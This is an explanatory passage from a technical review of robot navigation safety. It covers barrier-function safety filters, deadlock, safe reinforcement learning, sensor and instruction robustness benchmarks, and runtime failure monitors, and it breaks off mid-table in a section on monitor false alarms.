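A shield can be built without knowing how the policy works, but it requires at least a rough model of which actions are unsafe and when. If the model leaves out a staircase, the shield won't block a command that would drive the robot down it.

### A test with people walking past

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, tested a filter that uses only a colour camera and the robot's speed. They ran an ordinary barrier filter in a realistic simulation, where it received the positions of obstacles and people, then trained a neural network to imitate the filter's corrections from camera images. The network takes about 9 milliseconds to check a command on the robot's own computer.

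The team drove a wheeled robot through an outdoor area, a lobby and a library while people walked about. It tried three learned policies in each place, with ten runs each with the filter and ten without. The totals for the 180 runs are:

| | Without filter (90 runs) | With filter (90 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 37 | 62 |
| Hit a person | 29 | 10 |
| Hit a stationary obstacle | 22 | 9 |
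| Ran out of time | 2 | 9 |

With the filter, collisions fell from 51 to 19, a drop far too large to put down to chance. More runs timed out, but the robot still reached its goal much more often because fewer runs ended in a crash.

The filtered robot still collided in about one run in five, which would be unacceptable in a hospital. Imitating the original barrier filter from camera images explains only some of these collisions. In simulation, the original filter had collisions in 8.5% of runs, compared with 13.9% for the camera version and 47% without a filter. The original filter reacted to a person only if they had appeared in one of the last three camera frames it used, so it could miss someone approaching from the side. The team also trained a separate filter for each place, using a digital copy of that place, so the results don't show how well a filter would work in a new building.

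In *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025), a Go2 and a Unitree G1 humanoid avoided moving obstacles using a barrier function calculated from a map. The function resembles the height of a stretched sheet pinned down at every obstacle and pushed up in the free space between them. Neither robot hit anything. The humanoid briefly left its safe set, so the mathematical guarantee failed, but the engineers' safety margin prevented a collision.

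### When the guarantee holds

A proof that a filter is safe holds only if the robot's position estimate, obstacle map and motion model are accurate. An error in any of them can lead to unsafe motion even when the filter works as designed.

The filter reads the locations of some hazards, such as stairs, from a stored map. If the robot's position estimate is off by a metre, the simple filter can still permit a speed of 0.6 m/s as the wheels reach the top step.

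The second condition is an accurate map. In *Layered Safety*, Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026) rolled a ball through a room and compared a robot's maps with overhead video. A map made directly from each scan marked 10.93% of the occupied cells, and a standard map that built up confidence over time marked 24.61%. Their own method, which fills gaps between nearby detections and keeps cells marked for longer, marked 97.79%. A filter using either of the first two maps would have treated most of the occupied space as free.

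*A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) adds a second barrier function that keeps the robot out of areas it has not yet mapped. In the paper's tests, a small drone using the filter touched no obstacles in several indoor flights. A ground robot could use the same rule at blind corners. But the rule wouldn't help with a glass door, because the map may show the space behind the glass as explored and empty.

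The model of the robot's motion can also be wrong. A filter that assumes a cart brakes as it does when empty will let a loaded cart get too close, just as a protective field based on tests of an empty cart would. Yamaguchi and colleagues' proof for legged robots assumes that the legs accurately follow the speeds the filter sends them, which is hard to do on a slippery floor.

Old information causes similar errors. At 1 m/s, a position that is 0.2 seconds out of date is wrong by 20 cm. The requirements for a filter in the survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore include fresh position estimates, justified limits on their error and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. *CBF-RL* (2025) uses barrier functions during training to deal with noisy estimates, so the policy itself learns to avoid unsafe commands.

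An engineer can subtract known errors from h, as with the braking distance, but the wider margin may then keep the robot from passing through a doorway. Improving the robot's sensing can therefore be more useful than refining the proof.

### Deadlock

Ames and colleagues distinguish safety, which means that bad things don't happen, from liveness, which means that good things eventually happen. A barrier function guarantees only safety. Critics of safety filters object that a robot can stay safe but never reach its destination.

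Suppose a bed is standing across a corridor and the robot's goal is directly behind it. The policy keeps sending the robot straight towards the goal, and the filter keeps removing the part of the command that would take it into the bed. The robot slides along the bed until it is opposite the goal. The command then has no sideways part left, so the robot stays there. Unlike the freezing robot problem, this requires no uncertainty about people and can happen even when the map is complete and everything around the robot is still.

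Whether the robot gets stuck depends on the shape of the obstacle. In front of a round pillar, it stops only if it is exactly in line with the goal, and a small nudge sends it round one side. At the middle of a long flat bed, it stays stuck because the policy steers it back after every nudge. A U-shaped gap between beds is worse, since the robot has to drive away from its goal to get out and the filter always makes the smallest change to the policy's command. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies these unwanted resting points mathematically, along with cases in which a filtered robot circles forever.

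Deadlock can also become dangerous. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) reports that it occurred with every barrier method tested in a long experiment with several vehicles. The stuck vehicles eventually drifted into situations in which the researchers had not evaluated the filters, and collided.

In that paper, the program detects a deadlock when two vehicles keep similar headings for one second, then applies an escape command to each for another second. The command also passes through the filter, so the vehicles stay protected while they get free. But a fixed manoeuvre may not be enough in a U-shaped gap.

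*Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* describes the usual solution as a navigation layer that plans a route around places where the robot would get stuck. This seems to be the best solution for a single robot among beds and walls, if the planner and the filter use the same map. If only the filter's map includes a bed, the planner will keep sending the robot back to it.

Yamaguchi and colleagues instead use two filters in series. The first plans a short safe path, and the second quickly corrects the resulting speeds. Planning ahead helps the robot avoid a dead end, but only if the end is within the planned distance. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) changes the filter so that it guides the robot around an obstacle. This removes the unwanted resting points, but the robot may still fail to reach its goal among hollow obstacles such as the U-shaped gap.

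Two robots meeting in a warehouse aisle need a rule about which gives way. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) derives settings that rule out deadlock for any number of robots in its model. Its method also lets the operator decide which robots should yield. In simulation, the robots followed these priorities and still coordinated when some robots failed. Like reciprocal avoidance, the method relies on all parties running the same program, so it doesn't extend to encounters with people, such as a visitor in a hospital corridor.

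## Learning to navigate without dangerous trials

A safety filter corrects a navigation policy's commands, but engineers still have to produce the policy. They often use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries movements, receives a numerical reward for good results and gradually favours the movements that earned more. The program learns what to avoid largely by doing it, so a robot trained this way would have to fall down stairs several times to learn to avoid them.

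Amodei, Olah and colleagues call this problem safe exploration in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Their example is a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. A badly mopped floor wastes a few minutes and teaches the robot something, but a mop in a socket could destroy the robot or start a fire. A robot that has no information about sockets cannot predict which experiment is dangerous. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) treat some prior knowledge as essential because nobody can certify any policy as safe without it.

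### A limit on average cost

Researchers often state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. At each time step, the robot is in some state, such as a position and speed, and takes an action. The next state depends on these two and on chance. The robot earns a reward, for example for getting closer to its goal, and may also incur a cost, for example 1 for touching an obstacle. If J_R is the total reward a policy earns in an average run and J_C is the total cost it incurs, the aim is to:

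maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

The engineer chooses the limit d. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that keeping reward and cost separate prevents a high reward from offsetting harmful behaviour.

Lagrangian methods, a common way to train such a policy, put a price λ on each unit of cost and maximise J_R − λ·J_C. After each batch of runs, the program adjusts the price:

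λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η controls how fast λ changes. Suppose the limit d is 25, the current policy has an average cost J_C of 60, and η is 0.01. The update then raises λ by 0.01 × (60 − 25) = 0.35. If λ started at zero, a shortcut that earns 1 extra point of reward but adds 2 units of cost now has a net value of 1 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.3, so it is still worth taking. After another batch with the same average cost, λ is 0.70 and the shortcut's net value is −0.4.

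The penalty rises only after the robot has exceeded the limit. In this example, the robot completes two batches of runs at more than twice the limit before the shortcut stops being worthwhile. Once the average cost drops below 25, the penalty falls and shortcuts may become worthwhile again. Vignola and colleagues note that the usual algorithms for these problems ensure safety only once training has converged, and may exceed the limit before then.

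Even the finished policy can do harm while staying within the limit, because J_C is an average. A policy that incurs no cost in nine runs and 250 in the tenth averages 25. Many versions of the problem also discount costs at later time steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a collision 200 steps into a run counts only about 13% as much as an equally harmful one at the start.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that a positive limit suits costs such as battery use or wear, but that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. They therefore set d, the limit on average cost, to zero. Since costs cannot be negative, the average can be zero only if the probability of incurring any cost is zero, so safe runs cannot offset an occasional catastrophic one.

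### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Researchers compare many of these methods on simulated tasks from Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in 2019, and from Safety-Gymnasium, a similar collection from 2023. In Safety Gym's PointGoal tasks, a simple robot has to reach a target while avoiding movable vases and circular hazard zones that it can drive through. Each run has a random layout, and a new target appears whenever the robot reaches the old one.

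In the version that Wendl and colleagues use, each time step adds a cost of 1 if the robot is touching a vase, 1 if a vase it has hit is moving faster than a set speed, and 1 if the robot is inside a hazard zone. A common cost limit in Safety-Gymnasium is 25 per run, so a robot that averages 25 time steps per run inside a hazard zone still meets it.

These rules make it easy to compare algorithms, but they are a poor model of a hospital. The robot can leave a hazard zone and carry on, which it could not do after driving down a staircase. A gentle touch receives the same cost per time step as a hard one. PointGoal tasks also have no pedestrians, so a low cost there doesn't show that a robot can avoid them.

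A cost limit of zero makes these tasks much harder. According to Wagner and colleagues, existing methods tend either to keep violating the limit or to become safe by achieving very little. One older method, constrained policy optimisation, cuts cost as fast as it can whenever the policy is over the limit. A robot that sometimes scrapes a door frame can lower its cost fastest by avoiding the doorway, so it may never learn to go through carefully.

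At each update, SB-TRPO estimates the largest cut in cost it could achieve with a small change to the policy. It requires only a fixed fraction of that cut, which leaves room to raise the reward. If the largest possible cut is 2.0 and the fraction is 0.7, the update must reduce the cost by at least 1.4. The robot can therefore keep using the doorway while it learns to stop scraping the frame.

Wagner and colleagues prove that, when the numbers of states and actions are finite, an idealised version of this rule reaches the lowest possible cost and the best reward available at that cost. They report that the practical version, which approximates the rule, combined high safety with strong task performance on Safety-Gymnasium. SB-TRPO may therefore produce a safer policy, but they deliberately leave out safety during training and assume that the robot makes its mistakes in a simulator or a controlled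 space.

### Starting from a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues aim to keep the robot within the limit from its first real run. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy trained in simulation or on recorded runs. This prior policy may be slow, but it has to be safe. The robot also learns a model of its own motion, made up of several neural networks. Large differences between the networks' predictions indicate unfamiliar conditions.

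Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if the robot takes that action and then follows the prior policy. If the total is below the limit d, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the prior policy takes over. Suppose the limit is 25, the robot has incurred a cost of 10, and the forecast is 8 plus a penalty of 4 for uncertainty. Ignoring discounting, the total is 22, so the new policy stays in control. In a less familiar spot, the penalty might be 9, which would bring the total to 27, and the prior policy would take over.

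The new policy tries riskier actions inside the learned model. A simulated run ends when the prior policy would have taken over, and the new policy then gets only the reward that the prior policy could be relied on to earn from that point. It therefore learns to avoid these takeovers whenever a safe alternative earns more. A bonus for visiting uncertain states makes the real runs more informative, so the forecasts become less pessimistic over time.

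In one PointGoal experiment, a backup policy that only braked kept the robot within the limit, but the robot learned more slowly than it did with a prior policy that also headed for the target. Policies that started from scratch failed to learn the task in 200 runs.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every run. The proof assumes that random disturbances follow a bell curve, that the robot's motion is smooth to a known degree and that the model's estimates of its own errors are reliable. It also assumes that the prior policy is safe for every plausible version of the robot's dynamics. This last assumption seems the hardest to check, because an engineer who overlooks wet floors may wrongly conclude that the policy is safe for every plausible version.

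The algorithm tolerated some departures from these assumptions. In simulation, it stayed within the limit even when random errors of up to 0.25, which did not follow a bell curve, were added to commands that ranged from −1 to 1. The team also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Hitting a tyre had a higher cost when the car was moving faster, because the cost depended on its kinetic energy. Over five repetitions, the car's average reward rose to about twice that of the prior policy, and its cost stayed within the limit throughout.

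The limit still applies to the average cost, so the result doesn't rule out the car hitting a tyre. Wendl and colleagues leave guarantees about particular states to future work, which would include a guarantee that a robot never touches a person.

### Testing a policy on many possible robots

Vignola and colleagues handle uncertainty by generating a set of models, each describing one way the robot might move. Their algorithm, SBSRL, lets the robot try a policy only if the predicted danger score is within the limit in every model. Suppose the limit is 15 and five models predict scores of 6, 8, 9, 11 and 21. A program that checked only the average, 11, would try the policy, but SBSRL rejects it because the robot might behave like the fifth model.

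The algorithm also requires each run to be informative enough, measured by the uncertainty along the robot's predicted path. If the policy with the highest reward meets this requirement, the robot does no extra exploring. Training ends when no safe policy meets it.

The safety proof needs at least one model to be close to the real robot. To ensure this with probability 1 − δ, the number of models M must satisfy:

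M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

Here n is the number of quantities that describe the robot's state, B limits how far the real motion may differ from the engineer's initial model, and φ is larger when the required match is closer. If n is 7, B and φ are both 1, and the chance of failure is 5%, the formula requires about 109,000 models. The team used 30 in its simulated tests of this version.

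For a real race car like the one above, Vignola and colleagues used five neural networks, a version they say the proof doesn't cover. They first collected 25,000 time steps of driving with a safe but mediocre policy, then did 75 training runs in each of three repetitions. The reward improved and the cost stayed within a limit of 15, which allowed minor contact with the tyres. A version that relied on the average prediction had higher costs. Three repetitions are few, but the comparison supports checking a policy against each model separately.

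A budget for minor contact is reasonable for a toy car among tyres, but on a hospital ward it would allow the robot to bump into a certain number of patients. Both algorithms also learn in separate runs, and someone or something has to return the robot to a starting position after each one. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that manual resets are difficult in practice, and a robot carrying medicines through a corridor has no natural point at which to start again.

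### Making the mistakes in simulation

The alternative is to train the robot entirely in simulation, where it can crash as often as necessary. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for the four-legged Unitree Go2 in *SEA-Nav*. The training took about an hour on one graphics card, with 2,048 simulated robots learning in parallel. It covered about 197 million time steps, which would take a real robot around 46 days of continuous movement at 50 steps per second.

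The policy ends in a barrier-function layer that limits how fast the robot may approach obstacles. This layer is part of the policy during training, unlike a filter that engineers add afterwards. The network learns to adjust the layer to allow faster approaches in open areas than in narrow passages.

Chen and colleagues give the robot extra practice at the moments before a crash. After many of the simulated collisions, the program returns the robot to its position, speed and posture from about two seconds earlier and lets it try again. Without these restarts, the robot would spend most of its training in open space. In the hardest simulated rooms, the full system reached its goal in 90% of runs and collided in 5%. The figures were 83% and 8% without the restarts, and about 74% and 12% without the barrier layer.

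The team then tested the policy on a real robot without further training, and compared it with the navigation system built into the Go2, which first makes a map. The collision rate counts every run with at least one collision, even if the robot went on to reach its goal. Each system had ten runs in each setting:

| Setting | SEA-Nav reached goal | SEA-Nav collided | Built-in system reached goal | Built-in system collided |
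|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered room | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Person crossing | 9 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Obstacle course | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Winding track | 10 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

SEA-Nav collided in 5 of 40 runs and the built-in system in 4. SEA-Nav was about three to five times as fast, which makes its collisions more serious. In the cluttered room, it averaged 1.6 m/s and the built-in system 0.5 m/s, so the same robot would have about ten times the kinetic energy with SEA-Nav. The crossing test was demanding because the person walked at about 1.5 m/s and started when the robot was roughly a metre away. Three other learned systems each hit the person once in ten runs, but a difference of one collision could easily be due to chance.

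The barrier layer didn't prevent all collisions, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that it could. It blends 41 laser readings into one smooth margin and limits the size of its corrections, which keeps the robot's movements steady but makes enforcement less strict. Sensor noise and delays weaken it further. The policy is also only for flat ground and cannot detect stairs, so an hour of training with simulated crashes did not teach it to avoid falling down them.

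Critics of simulation-only training argue that a policy may fail on a real floor in ways the simulator never reproduced. The race car's results partly support this, since it improved a good deal after learning from real driving. But its prior policy was deliberately cautious, so some of the improvement probably came from relaxing that caution rather than from correcting the simulator's errors.

For a robot that works among people, simulation still seems the better place to make mistakes during training. Engineers can then measure the remaining errors in a closed area and keep the policy fixed while the robot is in service. Methods such as SOOPER and SBSRL could be useful in that closed area, for example to learn how a loaded cart brakes on a new floor, because a mistake there would at worst dent a wall. A hospital that takes this approach may get a slower robot, but the robot will not learn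 by trial and error around patients.

### Exploring after deployment

A robot with a fixed policy is no longer learning to drive, but when it enters an unmapped corridor or meets an unfamiliar object, it still has to explore to find out where it can safely go. A robot's map usually divides the floor into cells that are free, occupied or not yet seen. If the planner counts unseen cells as free, it may plan a route over a staircase behind a door, but if it counts them as blocked, the robot can never leave the area it has already mapped.

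In *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), the robot treats unexplored places as unsafe until nearby measurements suggest otherwise. Each place has a danger value, such as the steepness of the ground, and is unsafe if that value exceeds a threshold. The robot measures the value where it stands, and a statistical model estimates a range for places it has not visited. The range widens with distance from the measurements. The robot may enter a place only if the top of the range is within the threshold. If only the bottom of the range is within the threshold, the place might be safe, so the robot takes more measurements from safe positions nearby.

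The method relies on danger changing gradually. In the simulated tests, the danger threshold was 4. If the danger at the robot's position is at most 2.5 and rises by at most 1 per metre, everything within 1.5 m is safe. The robot can go to the edge of that area, measure again and extend it.

Because the robot may slip as it moves, the version of the method that divides the floor into cells accepts a new cell only if the robot can reach it with no chance of sliding into an unsafe one, and can always return to its starting area. The version for continuous space does not guarantee a return because that would be too hard to compute. A robot using it should stay safe but may get stuck.

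If the robot gets stuck, the program can gradually relax its safety margin. If the margin starts at two standard deviations above the estimated danger and the estimates are accurate, the true danger exceeds that level about 2% of the time. Halving the margin raises this to about 16%. Shinde and colleagues suggest reporting the reduced margin to a user, who can then weigh safety against finishing the task. In a hospital, it would be safer to leave the robot where it is and send someone to fetch it.

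The method's assumptions also limit where it would work. The robot must start in a safe area and know exactly where it is and how likely it is to slip, which is difficult on an unfamiliar floor. A descending staircase breaks the assumption of gradual change, because the floor is level up to the top step. Measuring the slope under the wheels would give no warning, so the robot would still need a sensor aimed at the floor ahead.

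For a delivery robot, a reasonable compromise is to treat unseen space as free when choosing a route but as occupied when choosing a speed. The robot can then head for an unexplored doorway, as long as it can always stop on floor that its sensors have checked. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1.0 m/s², a robot with 2 m of checked floor ahead could travel at about 1.7 m/s, provided that nobody walks into its path and the sensors have missed nothing.

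Unfamiliar objects raise a similar problem because a camera cannot show how heavy or stable they are. Shinde and colleagues consider a robot arm that must push past bottles that look alike but differ in weight, friction and balance. The danger value is the angle at which a bottle tips, and the robot learns a separate estimate for each bottle from how that bottle responds to contact. The estimates depend on the robot's position relative to the bottle, so they remain useful after the bottle moves.

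A mobile robot could use the same approach to nudge a chair out of its way. However, the method does not account for collisions between objects, which is a serious omission in a crowded ward, where a chair that slides safely can still topple the drip stand behind it.

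## Unfamiliar buildings, degraded sensors and reworded instructions

A policy trained in simulation or in a closed test area has to work somewhere else. Researchers call a difference between training and service conditions a distribution shift. It can affect the place (a hospital opens a new wing), the sensing (a camera lens gets dirty), the robot's body (an engineer copies the software to a robot with a lower camera) or the wording of instructions (a new nurse phrases requests in an unusual way).

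A robot with a learned policy usually keeps moving in unfamiliar conditions, which is dangerous. The policy produces a movement command for any image it receives, including one unlike anything in its training data.

### New places

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, introduced VLN-PE, a simulator with realistic physics in which humanoid, four-legged and wheeled robots follow written directions. When the team moved existing policies to VLN-PE from an older simulator, in which agents glide without legs or wheels, the policies' success rate fell by about a third.

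In one experiment, a humanoid followed directions in seven simulated homes where its policy had not been trained. It reached its goal in 26% of runs and fell in 34%. After extra training on 441 routes in three other homes, it reached its goal in 29% of runs and fell in 14%. The change in success is small enough to be due to chance, but the drop in falls is not, so a test that measured only how often the robot reached its goal would have missed most of the benefit.

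Another policy, NaVid, is a large model that works from colour video alone. On the simulated humanoid, it succeeded in 22% of runs in the usual unfamiliar buildings, but in only 6% in a detailed 3D reconstruction of a laboratory, where it kept turning on the spot. The team suspects that the model was disrupted by visual noise in the reconstruction that people don't notice. If so, the drop was due more to the change in the images than to the new room.

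### How a depth error becomes a collision course

A depth camera measures a distance for each pixel. The mapping program follows a line from the camera in that pixel's direction, marks the floor cell at the measured distance as occupied and marks the cells between it and the camera as free. The planner then looks for a route through the free cells.

If a wall is 2 m away but the camera measures 2.5 m, the map shows half a metre of free floor where there is solid wall. A planner that keeps 0.4 m from obstacles may then plan a path to a point 0.1 m beyond the wall's real surface. The controller follows this path accurately, and a safety filter that uses the same map permits it. Only a separate sensor, such as the safety-rated scanner, can stop the robot in time.

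Distance readings that are too short make a robot map obstacles where the floor is empty. A depth camera with 640 by 480 pixels takes about 307,000 readings per image, so if one in a thousand is much too short, each image adds about 300 false points to the map. These points can make a corridor appear completely blocked.

### From RobustNav to NavTrust

*RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021), an early benchmark for such problems, seemed to show that a depth sensor would solve them. It tested simulated robots driving to given coordinates in flats. With only a colour camera, a robot succeeded in 98.8% of runs when the lens was clean and 33.6% when it was spattered with dirt or water. Adding a depth sensor raised the success rate with a spattered lens to 98.9%. The camera-only robots also collided with things more often when their images were poor, and more often still when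 their movements drifted too. The benchmark counted a collision whenever an obstacle made a movement fail.

VLN-PE gives similar results for dim light. NaVid's success rate fell from 22% to 10%, while the rate for a smaller policy with a depth sensor fell only from 19% to 17%. But in both benchmarks the depth readings stayed perfect while the camera images got worse, and real depth cameras have faults too.

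*NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) also corrupted the depth readings, and tested seven agents in simulated buildings. Four (L3MVN, VLFM, WMNav and PSL) search for a named object. The other three (ETPNav, NaVid and Uni-NaVid) follow written directions from two collections, Room-to-Room (R2R) and Room-across-Room (RxR). RxR's directions are more complex, so results from the two are not interchangeable. Under normal conditions, ETPNav's success rate was 65% on R2R and 56% on RxR.

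The eight camera corruptions were motion blur, dim light, dim light with sensor noise, spatter, lens flare, poor focus, an object covering part of the lens, and frames that randomly go black. The four depth corruptions were:

- random (Gaussian) noise, as from a cheap or jittery sensor
- missing data, as from glass or reflective surfaces
- multipath errors, in which light bounces off a corner or glossy surface before returning, so the surface seems too far away
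- quantization, which rounds distances and can hide small obstacles

To compare agents, Jiang and colleagues calculate a performance retention score. For each corruption, they divide the agent's success rate by its rate under normal conditions, and then they average the results:

retention = (1/K) · Σ (success under corruption k / normal success)

Here K is the number of corruptions. L3MVN normally succeeded in 50% of runs. With the four depth corruptions, it succeeded in 2%, 25%, 34% and 51%, so its retention score for depth is about 0.56. An agent can therefore get a moderate score even if it almost never reaches its goal under one of the corruptions. An agent that succeeds in only 10% of runs can also get a perfect score of 1, as long as the corruptions don't change its success rate.

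Poor focus, flare and spatter lowered success by only 6 or 7 percentage points on average. More serious faults did more harm to agents that relied on colour images alone. Randomly blacked-out frames lowered success by 22 to 27 points for NaVid, Uni-NaVid and PSL, compared with 15 for ETPNav and none for L3MVN, which both use depth. VLFM had the highest retention score under camera faults, at 0.94.

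Depth noise reversed this ranking:

| Agent | Normal success | With depth noise | With multipath errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3MVN | 50% | 2% | 34% |
| VLFM | 50% | 0% | 27% |
| WMNav | 55% | 49% | 47% |
| ETPNav (RxR) | 56% | 53% | 53% |

VLFM was the most robust agent when its colour camera failed and the least robust when its depth readings were noisy. A buyer who saw only the first result would overestimate its reliability.

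Jiang and colleagues attribute the collapse to how the agents use depth. False distances distort the maps that some agents use to make decisions. WMNav decides mainly from a panoramic colour image and uses depth only to place things in space, so bad readings affect it less. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because ETPNav chooses its waypoints from depth alone and still lost only 3 points to noise on RxR. Perhaps its neural network smooths out random errors that would each leave a false obstacle on an ordinary map, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

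ETPNav was not robust to every depth fault. Its success rate on RxR fell to 37% when depth data was missing, which is a concern in buildings with glass doors because glass can cause such gaps. On R2R, depth quantization cut its success rate from 65% to 48%. Its depth retention score was 0.87 on RxR and about 0.62 on R2R, where the corruptions were slightly stronger.

NavTrust measures whether the agent reaches its goal and how direct its route is, but not whether it hits anything. VLFM's 0% could mean that false obstacles kept it from moving, or that it drove into walls. A hospital would need to find out which, because a stationary robot can block a corridor, while one that crashes can injure people.

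### Reworded instructions

NavTrust also changed the wording of the directions without changing the route. A language model rewrote them in friendly, novice, professional and formal styles. In other tests, the team capitalised important words or masked less important ones. The table shows the change in success rate on RxR, in percentage points:

| Change to the directions | NaVid | Uni-NaVid | ETPNav |
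|---|---|---|---|
| Important words in capitals | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Masking at the 50% level | −12 | −21 | −28 |
| Friendly or novice style | −13 to −18 | −24 to −27 | −26 to −33 |
| Professional or formal style | −22 to −26 | −31 to −36 | −37 to −40 |

Formal wording lowered success more than masking did. Jiang and colleagues attribute this partly to rare synonyms that the agents had not learned to connect with objects and movements. ETPNav may have done worst because its language component is smaller and was trained on a narrow range of instruction styles.

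The language of the directions can matter even more. Uni-NaVid succeeded in 59% of runs with American English directions but only 12% with Hindi and 11% with Telugu. ETPNav, whose training included all these languages, succeeded in 54% to 60% of runs. A robot that misunderstands its directions may not hit anything, but it can end up somewhere that nobody has checked for stairs. NavTrust also tests malicious wording, which is a separate problem because someone chooses it to cause a failure.

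### Training for bad conditions

Jiang and colleagues used R2R to test several remedies for sensor faults in ETPNav. Data augmentation adds corrupted images and depth readings to the training data, with the fault either changing from frame to frame or staying the same for a whole run. In distillation, an agent already trained on such data guides the training of another. Adapters are small added networks that learn to correct corrupted input while most of the original network stays fixed.

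| Method | Camera retention | Depth retention | Success with depth noise | Success with missing depth data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, fault changes each frame | 0.89 | 0.67 | 33% | 51% |
| Augmentation, one fault per run | 0.92 | 0.72 | 59% | 25% |
| The same with stronger faults | 0.94 | 0.75 | 42% | 29% |
| Distillation | 0.93 | 0.85 | 42% | 66% |
| Adapters | 0.33 | 0.89 | 55% | 54% |

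No method did best on every test. The adapters gave the highest depth retention but made the agent nearly useless with a faulty camera, a failure the team attributes to an incompatibility with the image network. The strongest augmentation gave the best camera score, but with it the agent succeeded in only 29% of runs when depth data was missing. Distillation would be a better choice for a hospital with many glass doors, which can cause gaps in depth data, even though its camera score is slightly lower.

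The team used a language model to rewrite reworded instructions in the standard style before the agent received them. A fine-tuned version of the language model raised the retention score by 0.14 for NaVid, 0.20 for Uni-NaVid and 0.32 for ETPNav.

Another option is to let the robot adapt after delivery, but this can make it worse at navigating. Chattopadhyay and colleagues let their camera-only robot adapt without feedback on whether it was succeeding. One version learned by predicting which action it had taken between two successive images. Its success rate fell from 98% to 37%, even with a clean lens. Engineers should therefore retest a robot after it adapts, before it returns to work among people.

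To check its simulation findings, NavTrust ran Uni-NaVid and ETPNav on only one wheeled robot in a laboratory and counted the steps each needed to reach a goal. Both took 25 steps in normal conditions. With dim, noisy images, Uni-NaVid failed and ETPNav took 50 steps, or 42 after augmentation. These results agree with the simulations, but a single step count for each condition cannot establish a success rate. The reported conditions also did not include depth noise, which caused the worst failures in simulation.

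### Moving a policy to another robot

A policy learns what the world looks like from a particular height and how far the robot moves after each command. Both can change when an engineer installs it on a different robot. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of training the same policy in VLN-PE. The table gives its success rate in unfamiliar buildings:

| Robot | Trained only in the older simulator | Trained on data from this robot | Trained on data from all three robots and the older simulator |
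|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16.0% | 18.8% | 26.9% |
| Four-legged | 4.7% | 17.0% | 23.8% |
| Wheeled | 11.0% | 12.0% | 20.0% |

The four-legged robot did worst with the transferred policy, probably because its camera was only about 0.5 m above the floor. Training on all three robots helped each one, though some of the improvement may come from having more data. Even the best result is far too low for a delivery robot. The team also removed every route with stairs because the legged robots' walking controllers could not handle them reliably.

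After the team gave a humanoid's policy extra training in VLN-PE, its success rate rose from 16% to 23%, but the share of runs with a fall also rose, from 15% to 19%. The robot walked further in each run, about 8.6 m instead of 6.6 m, so the number of falls per 100 m was almost unchanged, at a little over two.

One humanoid can fall far more often than another under the same navigation policy. In *HumanoidVLN*, Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) ran four policies on four simulated humanoids over the same 933 routes. The simulator detected falls from how far and how fast the robot's body dropped, and ended the run when one occurred. With the policy NaVILA, a humanoid 1.61 m tall fell in 2.7% of runs, while the 1.80 m Unitree H1 fell in 71%. With another policy, DualVLN, the H1 fell in 27%.

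The H1's build is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the robot fell in only 9% to 23% of runs in unfamiliar buildings in VLN-PE's main tests, depending on the policy. The two simulators use different walking controllers, routes and navigation policies, and Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the controllers may have contributed. An engineer who changes the robot, its walking controller or its navigation policy should therefore test the new combination for falls, even if each part worked well in another robot.

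### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

No training set covers every building and fault, so a robot also needs a way to detect when its policy has become unreliable. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that learned policies will inevitably meet conditions their training did not cover, and that a monitor should give early warning of failure.

One approach is novelty detection. Engineers run the training images through a neural network and store its internal response to each one as a list of numbers. In service, a monitor measures how far each new response is from the stored ones, relative to their usual spread, and raises an alarm if the distance passes a threshold. Unfamiliar conditions are not always dangerous, so a harmless change such as a new mural may set off the alarm. The monitor may also miss a glass door that looks like the open doorways in the training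 images.

Another approach is to measure ensemble disagreement, or how much the predictions of several networks differ. The learning algorithm SOOPER also uses it to identify unfamiliar conditions. On a familiar floor, five networks might predict that a command will move the robot between 24 and 26 cm. If their predictions range from 10 to 40 cm on a wet floor, the monitor can slow or stop the robot. But networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake, which the monitor would then miss. Disagreement can also be harmless, because a policy may have two equally good ways to pass a pillar.

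Other monitors learn from recordings of successful and failed runs. They can recognise the early signs of a known failure, but may miss kinds of failure that were not in the recordings.

Researchers often score monitors by balanced accuracy, which *ReAP* (2026) defines as the average of the share of failed runs that set off an alarm and the share of successful runs that did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average. In one set of tests in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), five novelty detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.64 on familiar tasks and between 0.55 and 0.70 on unfamiliar ones. These tasks involved handling objects, so the scores may not carry over to navigation, but they are a reason not to assume that novelty detection works well.

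### False alarms and late alarms

*MOON* (2026) reports results for a monitor on simulated robots that follow written directions. Among runs that would have succeeded without an alarm, the false-alarm rate is the share in which the monitor raised one.

| | R2R routes | RxR routes |
|---|---|---|
| Intended false-alarm rate | 10% | 7.5% |
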